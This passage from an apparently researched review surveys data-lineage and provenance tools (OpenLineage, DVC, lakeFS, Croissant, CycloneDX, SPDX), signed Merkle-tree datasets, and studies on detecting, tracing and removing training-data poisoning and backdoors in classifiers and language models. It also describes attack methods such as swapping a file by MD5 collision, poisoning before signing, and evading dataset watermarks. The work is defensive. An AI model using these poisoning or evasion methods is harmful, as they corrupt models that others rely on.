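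OpenLineage is an open standard that lets the programs in a pipeline report their activity. Each job sends a message listing the datasets it read and wrote, and by default anyone who uses the message assumes that every input fed every output. *Toward More Precise Lineage*, by Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, gives the example of a job that reads tables A and B and writes tables C and D, where C comes only from A and D only from B. The default assumption produces four links, two of them false.

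If B contained poison, a developer following those links would throw out C as well as D, which is wasteful but safe. Missing links are more dangerous. They occur when one job passes data to the next in memory without saving a dataset in between, a connection the standard has had no way to express. Obuchowski and colleagues propose an experimental format that records each link explicitly and covers both cases.

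Even the new format does not trace individual records. OpenLineage's *Lineage Dataset Facet*, part of the documentation for version 1.53.0, describes links between datasets and between fields (columns, in a table). If a job merges ten hospitals' tables into one, OpenLineage can correctly record that the diagnosis column came from ten earlier diagnosis columns, but those links don't show which patients came from which hospital.

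### Versions of files

DVC and lakeFS keep every version of a dataset so that users can compare versions or go back to an earlier one. lakeFS acquired the DVC project in November 2025 (lakeFS, 2025), but the two programs work differently.

DVC computes a hash for each file, and for a folder it stores a list of the file names and their hashes, as DVC's *Internal Directories and Files* explains. A record has its own hash only if the builder stores it in its own file, as in a folder with one file per X-ray. If a million text records share one file, they share one hash, which can show that the file changed but not which records changed.

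DVC loses less information about duplicates than the deduplication programs described earlier. If the files `B/burns.txt` and `D/burns.txt` have the same content, DVC stores the content once but keeps both names in its list, so both suppliers stay on record.

*DVC* (Kuprieiev, skshetry and colleagues, version 3.67.1, March 2026) uses a weak hash function. The reference page for its tracking files lists MD5 as the only supported algorithm in the hash field, and cryptographers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. An attacker could make such a pair, submit the harmless file for review and swap in the poisoned one later. This doesn't work against a file that somebody else made, and MD5 still catches accidental damage.

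A lakeFS commit is a permanent snapshot of all the files, stored with the committer's name, the time, a message and any other details the committer adds. If a developer commits each supplier's delivery separately and records the supplier's name, the history shows which files came from whom. But once a program combines the deliveries into one large file, the history shows only who committed that file and when.

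lakeFS also merges complete files. Suppose two reviewers work on separate copies of a label file and correct different rows. lakeFS reports a conflict when they merge, and its automatic options keep one reviewer's whole file. The other reviewer's corrections survive only in the history.

### Descriptions and inventories

Many datasets come with a written description instead of a technical log. *Croissant* (2024) cites several templates for these descriptions, including datasheets, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021. In a datasheet, the builders answer questions about why and how they made a dataset. In 2024, the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards for describing a dataset's source, history and permitted uses in machine-readable form. Datasheets and these standards both describe the dataset as a whole.

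Croissant is a machine-readable format from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) sets out version 1.1, which uses PROV's vocabulary and can attach it to a dataset, a file, a column or a single value. In one example, different people labelled the images in a dataset. The description links the label column to a column of annotator numbers in the same file, so a user can find every label a particular person assigned. The builder of a merged dataset could link a column of hospital names in the same way.

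But Croissant can only describe columns that still exist, so it can't recover a hospital column that a merging program dropped. Provenance is also optional, unlike required properties such as the dataset's name, licence, creator and publication date. MLCommons' *Croissant 1.1 Standard* (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata and that Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1. Any number of those 700,000 datasets may have metadata that doesn't record where the data came from.

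File hashes are optional too, although the specification strongly recommends them for datasets with version numbers. Its first example gives 32-digit values for SHA-256, a hash function that outputs 64 hexadecimal digits, so a program that compared them with real files would always report an error.

The two main bill-of-materials formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as software inventories and now also cover AI models and datasets. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) is the second edition of that standard, and CycloneDX scheduled version 2.0 for autumn 2026. SPDX (2026) released a candidate for version 3.1 in January. According to SPDX, its dataset profile covers details such as a dataset's name, version, sources and licence. If somebody reports that a dataset is poisoned, a company with complete inventories can quickly find every product that used it, but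 the inventories won't help the company find the poisoned records.

| Tool or format | Version or date | Does it reach single records? |
|---|---|---|
| PROV-O | April 2013 | Yes, if somebody creates an entry for each one |
| OpenLineage | 1.53.0 | No, only datasets and columns |
| DVC | 3.67.1, March 2026 | Only if each record has its own file |
| lakeFS | 1.85.0 or later (Enterprise) | Only if each record has its own file |
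| Croissant | 1.1, January 2026 | Yes, if the data has a column for the source |
| CycloneDX | ECMA-424, 2nd edition, December 2025 | No, it lists whole datasets |
| SPDX | 3.1 release candidate, January 2026 | No, it describes whole datasets |

### From a hash to a signed dataset

An attacker who can edit the data may also be able to edit the record of its origin. Cryptography can expose such edits. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, describes a scheme for a dataset of about 9,600 recordings of traffic in Melbourne, each labelled with a type of vehicle. It works in three steps:

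1. Hash each record. A program hashes the audio file and the spectrogram made from it (a picture of the sound's frequencies). It joins these two hashes to the record's identifier and label, then hashes the result. Changing one label from "truck" to "car" produces a completely different hash.
2. Build a Merkle tree. The program joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. With four records, it computes *h*₁₂ from *h*₁ and *h*₂, computes *h*₃₄ from *h*₃ and *h*₄, and then computes the root from *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄. A change to any record changes the root.
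3. Sign the root. The supplier signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Before training, the developer rebuilds the tree from the data that arrived and stops if its root differs from the signed one.

A single hash of the whole dataset would also reveal a change, but the tree lets somebody check one record without having the others. To confirm that record 3 belongs to the dataset of four, a checker recomputes the root from the record itself, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of records. It is at most 14 for the traffic recordings and 34 for the 9.8 billion web pages left in Dolma 3 after deduplication. A hospital could use this to prove that a particular X-ray was in its delivery without showing anyone the other patients' images.

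Dahme signs with ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, because records of a model's origins may have to stay trustworthy for a decade or more. The paper also suggests publishing the root in a log that nobody can rewrite, so that a supplier cannot replace it unnoticed.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes an earlier design that covers more of the pipeline. Every dataset, program and model has a signed "manifest", which contains hashes of the object and can point to the manifests of its sources. A user can follow these pointers from a model to its training data and that data's sources. A shared ledger preserves the order in which suppliers published their manifests, since an attacker could set a computer's clock to a false date.

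For large files, Stokes and colleagues store a hash for each chunk or minibatch, the group of records a model learns from in one update. The training program can then check the data while reading it. But developers usually find the best minibatch size by trial and error, so the supplier would have to compute a separate set of hashes for every size they might try. Hashing each record, as Dahme does, avoids this problem.

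Merging makes both designs harder to use. A hash matches only an exact copy, so if the merging program removes an email address or even a space from a record, the record no longer matches the hash that the supplier signed. The pointers of Stokes and colleagues link whole datasets, so they would show that a merged dataset came from ten hospitals but not which hospital supplied which image.

One solution would be to store the original record's hash and the supplier's signed root in each merged record. An investigator could then prove that the supplier signed the original. To prove that the cleaned version is faithful to it, the investigator would still need to obtain the original record and rerun the cleaning program.

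### Attacks that a signature can and can't stop

Dahme proposed a defence and also tested an attack. Relabelling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up less than 3% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by only about three percentage points.

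The 0.5% figure understates the attack, because the 48 recordings were about a quarter of the truck recordings in the training set. The paper's numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since it reports relabelling 192 truck recordings at the highest poisoning rate, but the training set had only about 182.

If somebody changes those labels after the supplier signs the root, the roots won't match and training will stop, but this check won't catch wrong labels that the company labelling the recordings assigned before signing. Dahme lists a compromised labelling company among the possible attackers, but in the proposed design each stage signs its own output, so that company would sign the labels it had poisoned. The paper's experiments don't cover this case. Stokes and colleagues make the more modest claim that their system mitigates "one class of data poisoning attacks".

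| Attack | Would checking signatures reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody alters a dataset on its way to the developer | Yes |
| The new owner of an expired web domain replaces an image | Yes, if the publisher signed a hash of the original |
| An employee changes labels after signing | Yes, unless the employee can also use the signing key |
| Somebody re-uploads altered data under an honest supplier's name | Yes, if users insist on that supplier's signature |
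| An annotator assigns wrong labels before signing | No |
| A stranger posts poison in a comment section before the crawler visits | No |
| A supplier signs data that it poisoned itself | No |
| One attacker registers as ten suppliers | No, unless whoever issues the keys checks identities |

Signatures offer particularly little protection against the hostile web pages that Boisvert and colleagues tested, because the developer's own software produces the poisoned traces and the developer would sign them in good faith.

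### How complete AI bills of materials are

In practice, gaps in an inventory may matter more than the strength of its signature. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a free program from OWASP, a software-security foundation, that gathers what it can from a model's page and settings, writes a CycloneDX file, and scores the file's completeness out of 100.

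The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. The table gives the share of files that contained each kind of information.

| Information | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Fields required by the CycloneDX format | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training or other datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
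| Information about training | 0% |

The average score makes these files look better than they are. The required fields, such as the format's name and version, are worth 20 points, and the generator can always fill them in. Even the worst file scored 46.6. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

The training information field is empty in all 97,940 files, probably more because of the generator than the models. Many model pages say something about training, so the generator appears never to fill that field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limitations may affect which fields appear.

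The dataset figure is more informative because it varies plausibly between models. About 65% of models with a link to a paper also named a dataset, compared with 35% of the others. Overall, 39% named a dataset, far above the 7.1% that Jewitt and colleagues found across all of Hugging Face. This difference makes sense because rarely used models tend to have less documentation.

If someone discovered poison in a popular dataset, these inventories could not rule out that dataset's use for about 60% of the models. For the rest, they would list at least one dataset, but possibly not all of them. The user would then have to find out where that dataset's contents came from, which is often undocumented or scattered across papers and web pages.

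Generating the inventory during training would avoid some of this. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a program that does this and records the datasets along with hashes and a signature. The resulting file depends less on what people remember to write on a web page, but it would still list a merged dataset as one item unless the builder had recorded what was in it.

### What record-level lineage would cost

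The storage and computing costs of basic record-level lineage look small. Dolma 3 is a convenient example. These are estimates rather than measurements:

- A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for 9.8 billion web pages need about 314 gigabytes.
- Exact deduplication discarded 25.9 billion copies. Storing an eight-byte source number for each of them would take about 207 gigabytes.
- At four bytes per token, the 5.9 trillion tokens in the training mix take up about 24 terabytes. The hashes and source numbers together come to about 2% of that.
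- A processor core that hashes one gigabyte per second would get through 24 terabytes in less than seven hours. Pretraining and the other early stages for the largest Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on 1,024 processors.

Published figures for version control are also encouraging, though they cover whole files. lakeFS handled nearly 500,000 random lookups per second in a repository of 200 million files. Its developers estimated from two customers' file lists that, at 20 commits a day, each commit could reuse at least 99% of the previous one's index. But lakeFS never edits a stored file, so correcting one label in a one-gigabyte file means storing another gigabyte. Splitting 9.8 billion pages into separate files would create 49 times as many files as the test repository held.

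Much of the expense is likely to be labour. Programmers have to change every filter, cleaning tool and format converter so that it copies the source label, and somebody has to check that the labels are copied. For text written by a model, the pipeline must save the identifiers of all pages in the prompt. Adding lineage to an existing dataset is harder. The Data Provenance Initiative's long search through papers recovered sources only for whole datasets, not individual records. Signatures add the work of issuing keys, protecting them and replacing any that an attacker steals.

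### What laws and official guidance require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in many medical devices, to manage training data properly, including its "origin". The technical documentation for these systems must also describe the datasets and their provenance, where relevant in datasheets. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

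Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025 and will apply to older ones from August 2027. The Commission's template asks developers to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. An attacker's website would probably be too small to appear on the list, as would most of the 250 unrelated websites in the comment-section example.

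California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners, the collection period, the number of records (which can be a general range), and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data.

Security agencies have issued advice that deals more directly with poisoning. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners issued the guidance described earlier, which recommends a signed log of changes. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes newer guidance on AI bills of materials. That guidance groups the recommended information, including dataset provenance and hashes, into seven clusters, one of them for datasets.

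None of these rules expressly requires a source label on every record. Article 10 could lead a developer to add one, since it is hard to manage the quality of pooled hospital data without knowing which hospital supplied what. But the text doesn't specify the level of detail. A developer could follow the NSA guidance with one log entry per dataset. Under AB 2013, a company that merged X-rays from ten hospitals could name all ten on its website and still be unable to tell which images came from which hospital.

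## Using origin records to find, trace and remove poison

Very few experiments have tested whether knowing the origin of records helps a defender against poison. The closest to a direct comparison is an early one. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, simulated a network of devices that send training records to a developer, with some of the devices under an attacker's control. The developer also has some records known to be clean. The defence works as follows:

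1. Group the untrusted records by a field that the attacker can't forge, such as a device number or an account.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted records and another on all but one group.
3. Test both models on the trusted records. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, discard the group.
4. Repeat with the next group.

The researchers compared this with Calibrated RONI, an older defence that also measures how data changes a model's accuracy but judges records individually. The comparison roughly shows what grouping by source adds, although the methods also differ in other ways.

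In the main test, ten honest devices and two hostile ones supplied 1,000 records, of which 200 were poisoned. Without a defence, the attack lowered accuracy by about 20%. Grouping began to help once the developer had about 120 trusted records, and with 280 it did nearly as well as removing all the poison. Calibrated RONI did poorly even with more trusted records. Grouping also did better in a second test, which involved telling handwritten fours from zeros. However, the developer in that test had only 120 training records and needed 90 to 150 trusted ones. A developer with that much clean data might do better to train on it.

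The benefit also depended on how many devices were hostile. When each device sent 50 records and 30% of the devices were hostile, accuracy was 50% without a defence, 51% with Calibrated RONI and 73% with grouping. Perfect removal would have given 93%. With only 10% of devices hostile, grouping gave 83%, which was worse than the 86% without a defence. If a device is wrongly flagged as hostile, the developer loses all of its records. When each device sent 100 records, grouping stopped helping once half the devices were hostile.

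Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for developers with no trusted data. It tests the models on a random half of the untrusted records, leaving out those from the source being examined. In a small simulation, removing a hostile source appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the test half still contained that source's false labels. With those records left out, which is impossible without source labels, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%.

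The method suits detecting attacks on overall accuracy, the only kind the researchers tested. It would probably miss a backdoor, because the trusted records wouldn't contain the trigger, so both models would score about the same. It also requires training a model for every source, which takes little compute for small classifiers but is infeasible for a language model trained on millions of websites.

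### An audit by AI agents

In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) studied datasets that AI agents download for analysis, not for training. But like anyone who merges public data, the agents had to decide whether to trust a dataset posted by a stranger.

The researchers altered public datasets on five subjects, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, to support false conclusions. For example, they added invented studies from later years to a hiring dataset that ended in 2021. They put the altered versions, with misleading descriptions, in private repositories that looked public to the agents. They then asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to research each subject, without mentioning any dataset.

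Some agents also had instructions to act as rigorous, sceptical scientists. Others had these instructions and a "provenance audit" with five checks:

- Look for credible papers that use the dataset.
- Look at downloads, stars and other signs of popularity.
- Calculate simple statistics and look for odd or impossible values.
- Compare the dataset with others on the same subject.
- Consider whether someone has manipulated it to distort the results.

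The table gives the results for 150 runs under each condition.

| Outcome | No defence | Scientist instructions | Provenance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Agent noticed a problem with it | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Attack succeeded at least partly | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |

The audit reduced use of the poisoned data by 46 percentage points, or slightly more than half, but the agents still used it in 60 of the 150 runs. No audited run presented the false results without a warning. The agents recognised deliberate manipulation in only 58.67% of runs. In another 18.67%, they noticed false figures but attributed them to a mistake in method or reporting, a conclusion an honest reviewer could easily reach.

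The agents also often disagreed about the same dataset, and each was better on some subjects than on others. Treating a dataset as suspect if any of the three agents flagged it would have raised detection under the audit from 77% to 96%. In three runs, the audit rejected legitimate datasets because they contained real statistical anomalies.

Despite its name, the audit seems to have depended mostly on the data's content. Disagreement with other datasets best predicted which datasets the agents rated high-risk, followed by statistical anomalies. Papers and popularity were much weaker predictors, and they are also easy to fake or misread. Three of the four hosting sites count downloads by a dataset's own uploader. In the runs without an audit, one agent credited a poisoned dataset with a citation that belonged to the original.

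The experiment can't show how much the origin checks contributed, because Gyevnár and colleagues tested all five together, including the warning about manipulation. They also didn't give the agents any signed history. A hash from the original publisher would have shown that a copy had changed, but not whether the changes were false, and an attacker can describe them as improvements.

### Working backwards from an attack

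If a developer has lost the source labels but sees an attack succeed, the attack itself is a clue to the poisoned records. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start with one input that the model misclassified, such as a stop sign with a sticker, and search the training data for the records responsible:

1. For each record, estimate how the model's parameters would change if the model forgot it.
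2. Split the records into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Adjust a copy of the model so that it forgets one cluster, and see whether it still makes the same mistake with at least the same confidence. If so, treat that cluster as innocent and set it aside.
4. Split the remaining records again, and stop when no more innocent clusters can be found.

Let *x* be the attack input, *y* the wrong label, *F* the original model and *F*⁻ the copy that has forgotten a cluster. The loss ℓ is low when a model confidently gives the label *y*. Shan and colleagues treat the cluster as innocent if

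ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*) ≥ ℓ(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*)

In one test the original loss was 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when a copy of the model was made to unlearn a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 when the copy was made to unlearn a poisoned one. The method tests groups of records because a single poisoned record usually contributes too little to measure.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the records the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. It took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. Attackers who tried to disguise their poison mostly weakened their attacks. However, the tests covered only image and malware classifiers, and the standard backdoor tests on images used 10% poison, a far higher rate than a large merged dataset would probably contain. The method also requires the complete training data.

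Even a perfect trace identifies only the poisoned records, without showing who supplied them. Shan and colleagues expect investigators to combine it with provenance logs to find the vendor or the breached server. A few traced records could then be enough, because if ten poisoned records all have one contractor's label, the developer knows whose other work to examine. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, can trace errors directly to the participants who sent the poison because a federated system keeps track of who sent each update.

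### Tracing in language models

Most tracing methods for language models use gradients. A record's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters, so a record is suspect if its gradient resembles that of a harmful answer.

These methods can fail completely on backdoors. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of seven and eight billion parameters on 5,000 records, 250 of them poisoned, and used each method to pick the 250 records most likely to have caused the backdoor. Random picks would be right 5% of the time. Seven older methods were right between 4% and 8% of the time, while their own method, RepT, was right more than 99% of the time. RepT compares the model's internal state at the end of each prompt and the change needed to begin the answer.

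That result is impressive, but investigators had examples of the attack to work from. If the trigger was a fixed phrase, they could also have searched the data for it. The researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, and a 5% poisoning rate is high.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle for post-training data. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed all 939,343 records of a Tulu 3 dataset in about an hour on eight processors, partly by calculating gradients only for the last four blocks of the model. Accuracy, however, varies between models. They examined models that had learned to write insecure code and then begun giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. For each model, they compared the gradients of its harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones. The AUC for telling insecure programs from secure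 ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

A weak signal can still be useful for filtering. When Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3 records most closely aligned with unsafe answers, an automated attack on the resulting models succeeded up to 22% less often. But most of the roughly 188,000 deleted records looked harmless, so the signal would be a poor basis for accusing a supplier.

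Pretraining data is much harder to trace. *STRIDE* (2026) compared the predictions of several methods with the results of training on 256 different subsets of the data. The predictions of two older methods had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.15 with those results, and some other methods were too slow to finish on the largest model. *STRIDE*'s method did better, but the largest model had only 1.38 billion parameters and was trained on 18.2 billion tokens, about 1/320 of the Olmo 3 pretraining data.

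A high influence score also doesn't necessarily identify a record that states the claim being traced. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the records with most influence on a model's answer to a factual question often don't state the fact. This mismatch is smaller in larger models. An investigator tracing a planted claim could therefore end up at innocent records on a related subject.

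### Did this model use that dataset?

Once someone has found poison in a public dataset, users of existing models will want to know which ones trained on it. If the developers don't say, outsiders can sometimes test the model. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, describe three kinds of test:

- A backdoor watermark: the dataset's owner plants a harmless backdoor before release and later checks whether the model responds to it.
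- A watermark without a backdoor: the owner makes small changes that affect the model's confidence but don't cause errors.
- A fingerprint: the owner changes nothing and checks whether the model is unusually confident about records from the dataset.

A watermark can change very little of a dataset and still give strong evidence that a model was trained on it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) altered less than 0.005% of a language model's training tokens and could then detect the use of the dataset, with a probability of less than 10⁻⁵⁵ that the match was due to chance. The owner has to add the watermark before anyone downloads the data, so watermarking can't help with datasets already in circulation. Fingerprints can help with those datasets, but they often give false alarms.

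A negative result means little if the developer had a reason to hide the dataset. Zhu, Liang and colleagues trained image classifiers that evaded all eleven tests they tried. These tests can still help honest developers check an undocumented model, but they can identify only a dataset, not the records in it that caused harm.

### Withdrawing one supplier

Suppose a merged dataset has 1,000,000 records. One contractor supplied 20,000 of them, and 250 of those are poisoned. The developer learns that the contractor was hostile but not which records are poisoned.

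With correct labels, the developer deletes all 20,000 records. This removes every poisoned record, but also removes 19,750 clean ones, or just under 2% of the dataset.

Deduplication interferes with deletion by label only if the poisoned records had copies elsewhere. Unique records keep the contractor's label, so the deletion still removes them. But suppose another site had republished the contractor's entire output, the developer merged both versions, and deduplication kept one copy of each record at random. About half of the 20,000 surviving records would then have the other site's label. Deleting by label would leave about 125 poisoned records, more than the 100 that were enough to plant a backdoor in the tool-using agents described earlier. If the program always keeps the newest copy and the republished version is newer, the deletion removes none of the records.

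Keeping the names of all suppliers of each record would solve this, but only if the developer uses them cautiously. The usual rule would keep any record that a second supplier also sent, which here includes all 250 poisoned records. When a supplier is hostile, it's safer to delete everything it sent, including records that other suppliers also sent.

Without labels, the developer could search for the contractor's records if the original delivery still exists, though cleaning and paraphrasing would hide some matches. Otherwise the developer has to rely on a detector that ignores origin. The table uses the hypothetical detector from the earlier section, which catches 95% of poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean records.

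| Labels and method | Records deleted | Clean records lost | Poisoned records left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, delete the source | 20,000 | 19,750 | 0 |
| Labels kept at random, delete by label | 10,000 | 9,875 | 125 |
| Only the republisher's labels kept | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| No labels, delete 2% at random | 20,000 | 19,995 | 245 |
| No labels, delete what the detector flags | 10,235 | 9,998 | 12 or 13 |
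| No labels, discard the dataset | 1,000,000 | 999,750 | 0 |
| Correct labels, run the detector on the source only | 435 | about 198 | 12 or 13 |

The detector without labels does surprisingly well here, and loses fewer clean records than deleting the whole source. That result depends entirely on the assumed 95%. The text filters tested in *Phantom Transfer* caught at most 5.8% of the poison. At that rate, about 235 of the 250 poisoned records would remain. Deleting the whole source works no matter how well the attacker has disguised the poison.

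The last row combines both. Poison is 50 times as common in the contractor's records as in the whole dataset, so more than half of the 435 flagged records are poisoned. At a minute each, a reviewer could read them all in about seven hours, compared with 170 hours for the 10,235 records flagged without labels.

Labels could also help the developer discover that the contractor is hostile. An honest supplier of 20,000 records would produce about 200 false alarms, and chance would rarely push that above 245. The detector flags 435 of the contractor's records. If it caught only 30% of the poison, it would flag about 273, which would still stand out. In practice, honest suppliers with unusual data also produce many false alarms, so a high count justifies reading the records but doesn't prove an attack. This calculation suggests that labels can make a mediocre detector useful, but nobody has tested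 this on a real merged dataset.

### Copies that stay in use

Correcting the developer's own copy doesn't correct anyone else's. Other people may have built on the dataset, and the developer may not know who they are.

Copies of a dataset can remain available after it is withdrawn for ethical reasons. *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that used three collections of images of people: DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Labeled Faces in the Wild. DukeMTMC contained surveillance video of people on a university campus, filmed without their consent. Its creators took it down on 2 June 2019, according to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), but copies and altered versions remained available. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that researchers used DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M hundreds of times in papers published months after the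 datasets were withdrawn.

Altered versions of a dataset make its withdrawal harder to follow, since their names may not indicate the original. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, a post by one of the three researchers, counts at least 20 datasets that incorporate Labeled Faces in the Wild. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) reports that Labeled Faces in the Wild was still downloaded more than 3,000 times in one month.

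Use of a withdrawn dataset may eventually decline. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 GitHub projects that used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, and reports only four in December 2022. The search methods may have differed between the two counts, so the real decline could be smaller. People might also respond faster to a warning about poison, which could damage their own models, than to an ethical objection. But a warning on the original page won't reach someone who downloads a copy from a file-sharing site.

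### Repairing trained models

According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. Removing links from the dataset in 2024 did not change those models.

The most dependable repair is to retrain without the bad source, starting from a checkpoint saved before the model was first trained on it. To choose that checkpoint, the developer needs source labels and a record of the order in which the data was used. If the contractor's records were spread evenly through pretraining, almost no useful checkpoint will predate them. If the labels are wrong, the developer could pay for a full retraining and reintroduce the same backdoor, as might happen with the 125 poisoned records left in the example.

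Unlearning takes less computing than retraining but is less certain. Shan and colleagues note that methods with provable guarantees still take a lot of computing and work less well as the number of records to forget grows. Their own quick method only has to show whether a group of records contributed to an attack, so its success doesn't mean it would make a model safe to use. In this example, the developer would have to unlearn either 250 records that nobody has identified or all 20,000.

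Developers can't rely on ordinary further training to remove poison either. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) cites earlier work in which a backdoor survived safety training, and *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* warns that further training can't remove some kinds of poisoning. It also notes that a model trained on a poisoned model's answers can pick up the poison. A developer who collected such answers would find no record from the contractor in the new training set, and could trace the problem only if the lineage listed the first model as a source and linked that model to the data it was trained on.
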